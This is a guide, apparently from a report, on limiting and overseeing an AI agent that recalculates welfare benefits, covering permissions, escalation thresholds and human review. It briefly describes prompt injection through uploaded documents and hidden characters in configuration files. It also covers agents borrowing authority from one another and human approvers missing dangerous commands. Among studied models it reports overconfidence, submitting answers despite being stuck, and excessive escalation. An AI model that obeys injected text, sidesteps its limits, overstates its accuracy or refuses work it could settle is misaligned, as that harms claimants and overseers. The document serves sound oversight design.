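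Some actions need approval, and the specification should name the role that gives it. A reduction might need approval from one benefits officer, and a back-payment of more than £2,000 from two. The playbook allows automatic rules to act as checkpoints when there are too many actions for people to approve. A rule can confirm that a form is complete, but it can't weigh a claimant's explanation. If the office wants a person to decide at a checkpoint, the specification must therefore say so.

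The office also needs rules for handing work to other agents, because an agent could otherwise get around its own limits by asking one with more permissions to act for it. Under the playbook, when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. Suppose the recalculation agent may read incomes and propose awards, while a payments agent may make payments of up to £5,000. The recalculation agent has no authority to pay, so the payments agent can't pay anyone at its request. To allow such payments, the office has to give the recalculation agent explicit authority to request them, perhaps up to £100, and that lower limit then applies.

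This rule prevents agents from borrowing authority, but it doesn't make a group of agents safe. The Forum warns that agents that each stay within policy can still breach it together. Errors by a second agent are also harder to trace, as Safin and Balta point out, so the log should record which agent asked for what. Zheng and colleagues recommend assessing the whole system at once. This matters for the drilling-data agent, whose parts each rate C3 but together rate C4.

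### Why an instruction isn't a limit

The quickest way to set any of these limits is to write it into the agent's instructions, such as "never reduce an award without approval". But the model processes an instruction as text, along with everything else in the case. It will probably follow the instruction, but may misread it or give more weight to something else. A document that a claimant uploads could also contain a sentence that the model treats as a new instruction. Attackers do this deliberately, which is called prompt injection. Liu and colleagues cite an attack disclosed in 2025 that used hidden characters in configuration files to manipulate the output of two coding assistants.

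A limit enforced outside the model works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Safin and Balta recommend building the limit into the tool, a method they call tool fencing. When the agent tries to save a new amount in the award database, the database compares it with the old one and rejects any reduction that no official has approved. An auditor can test this by sending forbidden requests and checking that every one fails.

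The playbook requires a technical enforcement point for each boundary of the agent's authority, and it doesn't allow any critical boundary to depend solely on one AI system watching another. Under the playbook, the office also tests before launch whether staff can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely. The agent and the officer must have separate credentials, because an agent that can use the officer's login can approve its own cuts.

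Permissions limit how much harm an agent's poor work can cause, but they can't catch every error. The database can check that an increase is below £100, but not that the agent read the payslip correctly. The quality of work within the limits still depends on instructions and testing.

### Letting the agent grant but never refuse

One especially useful limit is one-sided authority, which lets the agent grant a request or raise an award but never refuse, cut or stop one. A wrong refusal can leave someone without rent money and puts the burden of appealing on them. A correct increase that arrives the same day helps the recipient, who has little reason to contest it. However, an increase is still legally a decision, so a ban on fully automated decisions could rule it out too.

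Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is testing the use of AI in its WISeR model, a six-year trial that began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's rules.

WISeR is only a partial example. The software can still flag a request as doubtful, and a clinician who works for the same company then decides. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves on care it doesn't pay for, so they have a reason to refuse requests. The trial also adds a check to treatments that Medicare had mostly covered without prior approval. Canada's visa system is a better example, because its automatic decisions can only be favourable.

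In the benefits office, "grant" needs a careful definition, because raising an award can still mean refusing part of a claim. Suppose the benefit rises by 50p for every £1 of lost earnings, and a claimant reports that her monthly pay has fallen by £160, which would raise her award by £80. If the tax register shows a fall of only £100, the agent would raise it by £50. The database would record an increase, but the office would have refused £30 of what she asked for. It would also be refusing part of her claim if the agent paid the full £80 but started a month late. To catch these partial refusals, the tool has to compare the new award with what the claimant's own report would give her, and send any shortfall to an official.

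The main objection to one-sided authority is that wrong grants also do harm. Suppose the agent raises 3,000 awards a month and sets 2% of them £40 a month too high. In the first month, the office overpays £2,400 across 60 awards. If nobody corrects the errors and each month adds 60 more, the office will have overpaid £187,200 by the end of the year. A claimant whose award was wrong from the first month will have received £480 too much.

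A claimant who is wrongly granted a benefit may later have to pay it back. The UK government, for example, can reclaim overpaid Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, even when its own mistake caused the overpayment. If she has already spent the money, she is left with a debt, and repaying it cuts her later income. Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair showed how much harm recovering supposed overpayments can do.

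The agent can still grant increases despite this objection, but only within limits. It should raise an award without an official only if a register confirms the change, which also makes false reports less profitable. The increase should stay below a cap, and officials should check a sample soon after payment. If they find and correct each error after its second payment, the year's 720 errors cost £57,600 in total, and no claimant is overpaid by more than £80. Before launch, the office should also establish whether the law lets it write off overpayments that the agent caused, at least when the claimant reported her circumstances honestly. Only an official should be able to start recovering overpayments that aren't written off.

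### The benefits office, step by step

The office can now divide the recalculation into steps and set limits for each. The table uses Feng's roles, except that the observer can intervene, as in Safin and Balta's version. The amounts are illustrative.

| Step | Official's role | Agent's reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the report to the claimant's file | Observer | Read-only | The work is routine, and a mismatch can be caught before any award changes |
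| 2. Look up her pay, rent and household | Observer | Read-only, for this claimant and only while the case is open | The agent can't alter the registers, but the data are sensitive |
| 3. Settle any question of whether she still qualifies | Operator | Read-only | Entitlement decisions have a high risk score, and the law may reserve them for officials |
| 4. Calculate the new award and save it as pending | Observer | Reversible change | The pending award pays nobody, and an official can delete it |
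| 5. Put a confirmed increase of up to £100 a month into effect | Observer | Committed change, within the caps | Delay hurts the claimant, and the caps limit the cost of errors |
| 6. Put a cut, stop, refusal or larger increase into effect | Approver | Committed change that only an official can release | A mistake could cause hardship or a large overpayment |
| 7. Send the decision letter | Observer after step 5, approver after step 6 | Committed change, using a fixed template | Nobody can unsend a letter, and the claimant may act on it at once |

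Most cases should skip step 3. A fixed list of changes, such as a partner moving in or the claimant going abroad, can identify the few cases that need it because they raise a question of entitlement. The agent shouldn't choose these cases itself, because it could mistake a legal question for a calculation. In step 4, the agent should supply the figures but leave the arithmetic to an ordinary calculator, which already does it reliably.

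If the register confirms that the claimant's pay has fallen by £160, the agent raises her award by £80 and sends the letter the same day. If her pay had risen by £160 instead, the same calculation would cut her award by £80, and the case would wait for an official. The agent can make either change equally well, since each alters one number in the same database. The office treats them differently because a mistaken cut would harm the claimant more than a mistaken increase.

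These limits also determine how much time the office can save. If most of the changes claimants report are pay rises, an official will still decide most cases. The agent will shorten the preparation of each file but make few of the decisions.

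## Deciding when the agent must hand over to a human

The benefits office has already reserved every cut, refusal and large increase for an official. The agent decides only small increases that a register confirms, perhaps 3,000 a month. It will get some of these wrong, for example by treating one month of unpaid leave as a permanent drop in pay. The office therefore needs triggers, which are conditions that make the agent stop and hand over a case it could otherwise settle alone.

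### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | The increase exceeds £100 a month, or the office has recorded the claimant as vulnerable | Every case that meets a condition the office can write down | Risks nobody foresaw, and facts that aren't in a database field |
| The agent's own doubt | The agent puts its chance of being right below a set level | Untidy cases that no rule describes | Mistakes the agent makes with high confidence |
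| An outside check that disagrees | A second program reads the same payslip and gets a different figure | Some confident mistakes | Mistakes that the agent and the checker share |
| The claimant's request | She replies that the new amount looks wrong | Facts that only she has | Mistakes she doesn't notice or doesn't feel able to challenge |

Fixed rules work best on database fields. A rule can check exactly whether an increase is above £100, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends deterministic rules for exact policy violations like this. Vulnerability is harder to detect with a fixed rule. One claimant's file may have a vulnerability marker, while another claimant mentions her breakdown only in a message, and a rule that searches messages for particular phrases is fragile.

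In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 400 invented healthcare cases, about a third of which required a handover to a human. Even with instructions to look for warning signs, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the required handovers. Adding rules that searched the text for danger signs, contradictions and missing facts cut the misses to between 12% and 24%. But when the researchers reworded 30 of the trigger phrases, the rules recognised none of the new versions. One rule also raised a false alarm because it found "arm" and "numb" inside "pharmacy, lot number". A single author decided which cases needed a handover, without clinicians, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the rules' failure on reworded text.

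In the same experiment, the models' stated confidence was of little use. It averaged between 83% and 95% and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. A policy that relied on confidence alone changed none of the models' actions, and adding confidence to the text rules brought no consistent benefit.

An outside check is most useful if it works differently from the agent. For example, a register can confirm the employer. A second language model is a weaker check because it may fail on the same cases. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) tested two programming models from one family and found that the larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks the smaller one had failed. Because two wrong answers can differ, comparing them would probably have exposed some of the 43 failures, but not all.

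Some customer-service systems treat a request for a human as only one of several signals. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes an agent that uses routing signals to propose a handover, then applies fixed rules about the state of the conversation to decide whether it happens. This is reasonable for a shop, but a benefits office should accept the first clear request, especially where the law gives claimants a right to human intervention. The office can't rely on requests to find most errors, though, because claimants who are overpaid have little reason to complain.

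Any one of the four triggers should be enough to stop the agent. In particular, high confidence should never override a fixed rule.

### Calculating the threshold

To use the agent's estimate of its own accuracy, the office has to choose an escalation threshold. The agent hands over to a human when *p*, the probability that its decision is right, is below this threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold from two costs.

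- If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error.
- If the agent escalates, the cost is that of a review.

Acting is worthwhile only if its expected cost is no higher than that of a review. Rearranging gives the rule:

**Act only if *p* ≥ 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost).**

Suppose a review takes £20 of an official's time, and an ordinary error costs £400 by the time the office has found it, corrected it and dealt with the consequences. The threshold is 1 − 20/400, or 0.95. At that threshold the agent is wrong in one case out of 20, so its errors cost an average of £20 per case, the same as a review. If a wrong cut costs £4,000, the threshold rises to 0.995, or one error in 200 cases.

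This formula assumes that the human is always right. The assumption suits the study, which uses human decisions as the correct answers, but officials make mistakes too. If they err in 3% of the cases they review, escalating an ordinary case costs £20 for the review plus an average of £12 for the official's errors. Shaikh's model allows for this by including the accuracy of whoever takes over. In his paper that is a stronger AI model, but the algebra is the same for an official. When the agent has finished its work and must either act or hand over, the rule becomes:

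**Act only if *p* ≥ reviewer's accuracy − (review cost ÷ error cost).**

| | Ordinary error (£400) | Wrong cut (£4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of escalating if officials never err | £20 | £20 |
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Cost of escalating if officials err in 3% of cases | £32 | £140 |
| Threshold | 0.92 | 0.965 |

The thresholds fall because a less reliable official improves the agent's decisions less. With this official, the threshold can't exceed 0.97 however serious an error is, because above that point the agent makes fewer mistakes than the official.

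An office could misuse this result, which taken literally means that the agent should decide more cases alone when officials are less accurate. It is usually better to improve the officials' review. The 3% error rate may also be too low, because it covers all files, and officials may err far more often on those the agent escalates, which tend to be difficult. The office should measure officials' accuracy on escalated cases.

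An official must still decide every cut, whatever the formula's result. The office can use the formula to work out how accurate the agent would have to be, on cost grounds alone, before anyone considered relaxing that rule.

### An agent that is five points too confident

The threshold applies to the true probability that the agent is right, but the office sees only an estimate. Suppose the threshold is 95% and the agent's estimates are always five percentage points too high. The agent will treat a 91% chance of being right as 96%, and act. It will decide every case with a true chance between 90% and 95%, although all of these should have gone to an official.

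If 1,000 cases are spread evenly over that range, the agent will get about 75 wrong, at a cost of £30,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost £20,000 (assuming again that officials never err), so the overconfidence costs the office £10,000. For cuts, the affected cases are those where the agent's true chance of being right is between 94.5% and 99.5%. The agent would get only about 30 in 1,000 wrong, but these errors would cost £120,000, which is £100,000 more than the reviews. The same five points of overconfidence cost the office ten times as much for cuts because each error costs ten times as much.

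DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises as an agent becomes more overconfident or more underconfident. An underconfident agent wastes officials' time on cases it could have settled.

If the bias is known and constant, the office can raise the threshold by five points to compensate. The agent would then have to state 100% confidence before acting in ordinary cases and 104.5% before making a cut, so no confidence it could state would justify letting it make cuts. A modest bias can therefore make an agent's confidence useless for the decisions where errors matter most.

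### What the money figure leaves out

The office pays for the reviews, but the claimant bears much of the harm from an error. If the £400 covers only the staff time needed to correct a mistake, it omits the late rent, the expensive loan and the hours on the phone. A lower figure lets the agent do more work alone, so managers with a savings target have a reason to choose one.

An average also hides the worst cases. If 99 wrong benefit cuts cost £500 each and one leads to an eviction that costs £350,000, the average is about £4,000, but the eviction differs from the other errors in kind as well as cost. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether an agent is fit to deploy, which lets an organisation limit the probability of a specified severe event separately from the average cost. A benefits office could set such a limit on leaving a household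 without any payment.

The sum also treats errors as interchangeable. Fifty mistakes spread across all claimants count the same as 50 that affect only people with irregular earnings, though the second pattern may be discriminatory. Some errors, such as unlawful decisions, can't be judged by their cost.

The calculation still has value despite these objections. An office that refuses to say how much worse a missed handover is than an unnecessary one still chooses a threshold, but doesn't show its reasons. It should agree on a figure before it sees how many cases the resulting threshold sends to officials, then try others. In their healthcare test, Zheng, Yao and colleagues decided in advance to treat a missed handover as five times as bad as an unnecessary one, and later repeated the analysis with ratios from 1 to 1 up to 20 to 1.

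### How models choose between acting and escalating

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether models escalate at a sensible point. They had eight models from four families predict human decisions recorded in several large datasets: which hotel guests had cancelled, which loan applications a lender had approved, which Wikipedia comments readers had labelled toxic and which of two films a viewer had preferred. A fifth dataset, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a robustness check. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs the model also received an accuracy signal, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved.

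The researchers compared cases with different signals to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The estimates ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means the model would probably escalate most cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family reliably predicted its threshold. Two Qwen models had thresholds of 56% and 81%, so an office that replaced one with the other could change how many cases reached its officials without changing any settings.

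The researchers then removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but for particular groups of cases it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Two models then received instructions to treat a wrong answer as four times as bad as escalating. Under those instructions, a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

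| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The combination helped both models considerably, but even the better one still chose wrongly in about one case in eight.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, did much better. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal and compare the two costs. It then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film data, which it hadn't seen in training. Without the signal, its score on the hotel and loan cases fell to about 84% because it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, though it calculated correctly from that figure. At the cost ratio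 of 4 to 1, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The training had therefore taught the model the arithmetic, which ordinary software can do. It is harder to know how likely a given decision is to be right. An office can partly work this out by having officials check past cases and recording the agent's accuracy for each type of case. If the agent is right in 99% of cases with a single employer and 88% of those with self-employment, software outside the agent can let it act on the first type and escalate the second. High thresholds need a lot of evidence, though. Even if officials find no errors, they must check about 600 cases to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%.

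The study didn't include a government task or a frontier model. Loan approval comes closest to the benefits office's work, but it is a yes-or-no prediction, whereas an award depends on several facts and a calculation.

### Confidence in newer systems

Later tests suggest that overconfidence persists. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. The estimates were most accurate when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs, so an office might ask its agent to look for mistakes in an award rather than confirm that it is right.

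*Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line computer tasks and found that every model predicted more success than it achieved. On one set of tasks, the gap was 13 points for GLM-5.2, the best of them, and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. Both gaps are far larger than the five points that made confidence useless for cuts.

Overconfident estimates can still help if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Chatrath and colleagues tested this with 16 systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a confidence figure with its answer, and low-confidence answers went to a reviewer whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the system and reviewer together to reach a target of 76%, the reviewer had to check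 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An office that compared the two systems by accuracy alone would have missed this difference of about ten reviews per 100 cases.

The experiment also shows two limits of thresholds. With the assumed reviewer, no threshold could raise combined accuracy above 90%. Some systems also used very few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different values across all 750 cases. If an agent only states 90%, 95% or 99%, thresholds of 96% and 98% will send the same files to an official.

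### Noticing that a fact is missing

Some cases can't be settled by more careful reasoning because a fact is missing. A claimant may write that her son "mostly" lives with his father now, without saying how many nights he spends at her home. The agent should ask for the number, but it could instead pick a plausible one and carry on.

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether agents ask a human for help when they need it. They took 300 programming and database tasks that models could mostly solve and made three to five essential facts in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask a simulated human, who supplied a fact only if the question was about one of these gaps.

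The test's main score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that are about a real gap, with recall, the share of the gaps it asks about. The score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds 80% of the gaps scores only 14.5% if 8% of its questions are relevant.

| | Database tasks solved with all facts | Solved when the agent had to ask | Ask-F1 | Programming tasks solved with all facts | Solved when the agent had to ask | Ask-F1 |
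|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

A task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but sometimes submitted an answer even after writing that it was stuck. Handing over to a human only when the agent asks for help would miss both failures, although a program that scans the agent's working notes for statements that it is stuck might catch some of the second kind.

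Newer models score much higher. Claude Opus 4.7 led an earlier ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 27.67, which appears to be the percentage of tasks solved. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. The newer list doesn't name its measure, but if the scale is the same, the April finding that no frontier model asks well enough is out of date. The best model would still fail about a fifth of the tasks, and a claimant may not answer at once, as the benchmark's simulated human always does.

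An agent can also ask for clarification when it should hand the case over. In the healthcare test, one small model asked for clarification in 70% of the cases it should have handed over, and handed over only 10%. The benefits office could let its agent ask a claimant one question, then require it to hand the case over if the reply doesn't resolve the uncertainty.

### Escalating partway through a case

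An agent often discovers a gap only after starting work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude read the database tasks but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A single check at the start of a case would therefore miss most gaps.

In Shaikh's August 2026 paper, the agent decides at every step whether to escalate. The system keeps a running estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right, and hands over to a human when the estimate falls too low. The estimate has to be about the final outcome, a point that *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also makes. An agent could read a payslip correctly and apply the right formula, but still produce a wrong award because the payslip was from a job the claimant had left.

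Shaikh tested a simple handover rule on 257 programming tasks. A small model worked on each task and passed it to a larger one if the estimated chance of success dropped below 50%. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%, and the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. The pair generated about as much text as the small model alone would have, because stopping unpromising attempts early saved about as much text as the larger model added.

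At the start of the work, however, the estimates were barely better than chance at telling future successes from failures. They improved as the work went on. In a separate simulation, Shaikh added cases in which the model was wrong but showed every sign of success. When these made up 30% of the failures, they lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7% and made the system escalate less often. A falling escalation rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has improved.

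This is one small experiment in which the "human" was another model, and it relied on word-by-word probabilities that many commercial AI services don't provide. A benefits office can use a simpler version by checking the triggers again after each step, and always before an award takes effect. If the agent stops at that point, the official receives a pending record and doesn't have to reverse a payment.

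### What the official receives

The office has to write its own handover procedure because there is no standard one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes escalation from agent to human as a pattern rather than a settled protocol, and found no general method for prioritising and verifying the human's part of the work.

A short summary from the agent isn't enough, because it can lose the conditions that made the handover necessary. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how binding constraints weaken when one agent passes work to another. A note that an award "must not take effect until the official confirms the child's address" could become a remark that the address "may need checking", which the next reader can ignore. In the study's test cases, the original record specifies what is blocking the work, who can resolve it, which actions remain forbidden and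 what the agent may do meanwhile. These four items would make good compulsory fields in a handover record.

The official also needs the evidence itself. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering, recommends that agents turn raw logs into evidence people can use, and that escalation preserve independent judgement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises against counting an explanation as evidence unless it makes a check possible. An official can check a payslip with the disputed figure marked, but not a paragraph explaining why the agent trusts the tax register.

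In the table, the agent hands over to a human the case of the claimant who reports that her monthly pay has fallen by £160, but whose register entry shows a fall of only £100.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Should her award rise by £80, as her report implies, or by £50, as the register implies? |
| Trigger | Fixed rule: the calculated award is lower than her own report would give |
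| Evidence | Her payslip and the register entry, with the two figures marked, and her original message |
| Work already done | The agent has put the undisputed £50 into effect and saved the other £30 as pending |
| Still forbidden | Refusing the £30, closing the case or telling her that the decision is final |
| Who may decide | The benefits officer on duty, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | Two working days before the next payment run |
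| If nobody answers | The £50 continues, the £30 stays pending and the case goes to the team manager |

The trigger matters because it helps the official work out what sort of problem to look for. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for shared work, has the agent choose a category such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. A benefits officer can resolve a lack of evidence by phoning an employer, but a conflict between policies may need a lawyer. The table omits the agent's recommendation because seeing it too early can sway the official's judgement.

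The person named must be able to grant the £80, refuse it or ask for more evidence, and must have access to the systems for doing so. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an escalation can't end in an accountable decision without a named owner. CHAP's procedure for passing work between shifts requires the receiving person to accept the tasks before the system reassigns them. The benefits office could do the same, and make the team manager responsible for every file that no officer has yet accepted.

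### When nobody answers

Published designs differ on what an agent should do when no human replies. CHAP lets an agent ask a small question with a list of possible answers and a default, which it uses if nobody replies in time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) keeps the agent suspended until the named authority responds. A default is acceptable if the wrong choice does no harm, such as which of two officers should receive a routine notice, but the agent should never treat silence as approval of a cut.

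Waiting can also hurt the claimant. While an £80 cut waits in a queue, she keeps receiving the old amount, and each month adds £80 to a debt she may have to repay. The deadline should therefore depend on the next payment date, not on a general target such as ten working days. If the deadline passes, the file should move to the deputy and then to the manager, and the office should warn her that her award may go down. The agent can move the file and send the warning without making the cut.

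When a claimant is due a large increase, she may go short while she waits for an official to approve it. Suppose her award should rise by £250 a month and the agent may grant only £100 of that alone. The office could let the agent pay the £100 and leave the remaining £150 for an official to decide. The specification must explicitly permit this and allow it only once per change.

The office should log every missed deadline together with the trigger that caused the handover. If one trigger accounts for most of them, the cause may be an unclear policy or a missing data connection that the office can fix. Before launch, the office should also estimate how many files each trigger will hand over. At 10,000 cases a month, even a 5% escalation rate means officials need time to read 500 files.

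## Making human review more than a formality

The officer who opens the file on the disputed £30 has the evidence, the authority to decide and a deadline. The office may still be paying for a review that doesn't protect anyone, because she might approve whatever the agent has prepared if she trusts the software, has 40 more files to read or no longer remembers how to do the calculation herself.

### How people treat a machine's advice

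Many policies assume that a person who checks an algorithm's output will catch its mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds little support for this assumption. People often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and giving them special training, an explanation of the output or the power to overrule the algorithm often doesn't help. Green also warns that a compulsory sign-off can make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame from the managers who bought it to the official who signed. US policymakers are still quickly making human review their default safeguard, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

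Poor review is often attributed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, but experiments with public-sector decisions suggest a more complicated explanation. In a Dutch experiment, participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human. A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this difference by ethnicity. It took place soon after the childcare benefits affair, which may have made the participants more cautious.

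*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that Dutch police officers who tried out a mock predictive policing system were also selective, following recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers can correct recommendations they disagree with, but are less likely to notice a mistake they would have made themselves.

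The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that tested how much they would pay back to a lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" kind had no access to either.

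Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such bias, and those who used the generic AI were biased against women. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians.

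Participants often overruled the AI. When it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and they overruled it partly to suit their own preferences. Reviewers can therefore disagree with a system often and still not remove its bias. These results did not come from a benefits office, and the AI was a simple prediction model, so their direction is more informative than their exact size.

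Poland's profiling of the unemployed shows what can happen when officials distrust a system but have little practical power to correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, job centre staff used a computer program to interview unemployed people, and the program scored each entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The profiles held 2%, 65% and 33% of people, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

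Clerks could change a person's profile, but the usual figure is that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. HIIG's explanation is that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. Trust in the software is a poor explanation, because in an official evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change the system. Some clerks may also have avoided a result they disagreed with by entering a different answer during the interview, which the figure would not count.

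Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Supervising an agent

An agent's result is harder to check than a single prediction because it depends on many earlier steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that officials can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. For example, a new award of £412 looks equally plausible whether the agent read this month's payslip or last year's.

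In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. An officer in the benefits office would make a similar mistake by confirming that every field in the file contains a number but never comparing the payslip's date with the date of the reported change.

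A better interface may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants who saw the agent's steps and summaries missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then tried an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The office would have to test accuracy before buying such an interface, because officers could be satisfied with it and finish reviews sooner while missing just as many mistakes.

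People and agents may be good at finding different errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the outputs made physical and scientific sense. For one group of agents, the human detected 12% of the errors in each of two experiments and 26% in a third. These shares don't measure how many errors the human could have found, because other agents caught some errors first.

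Much of the numerical evidence comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how well people check the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

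The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the checker had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the checker's 937. The testers also seemed to get worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

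Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with its own checker, so it has an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Spotting a dangerous command is also different from judging whether a claimant's explanation is credible. Even so, the decline over a session is a reason for concern for any office that plans to have officers approve files all day.

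People may pay more attention to substantial questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must reflect taste, since programmers can reasonably want different plans but will usually agree about deleting a database. The difference still supports asking a benefits officer to make one real decision per case instead of clicking through seven steps.

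As users gain experience, they also approve fewer steps in advance and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data showing that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of the agent's steps. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may suit software, where a programmer can restore an earlier version, but if an official intervenes only after someone's benefits have been wrongly cut, that person may already be short of rent.

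### How many officers the office needs

If the agent hands over 20% of the office's 10,000 monthly cases and each takes 20 minutes to review, the 2,000 reviews will take about 667 hours a month. The office would need roughly six officers to do them if each has 110 hours a month for reviews after leave, training and other duties.

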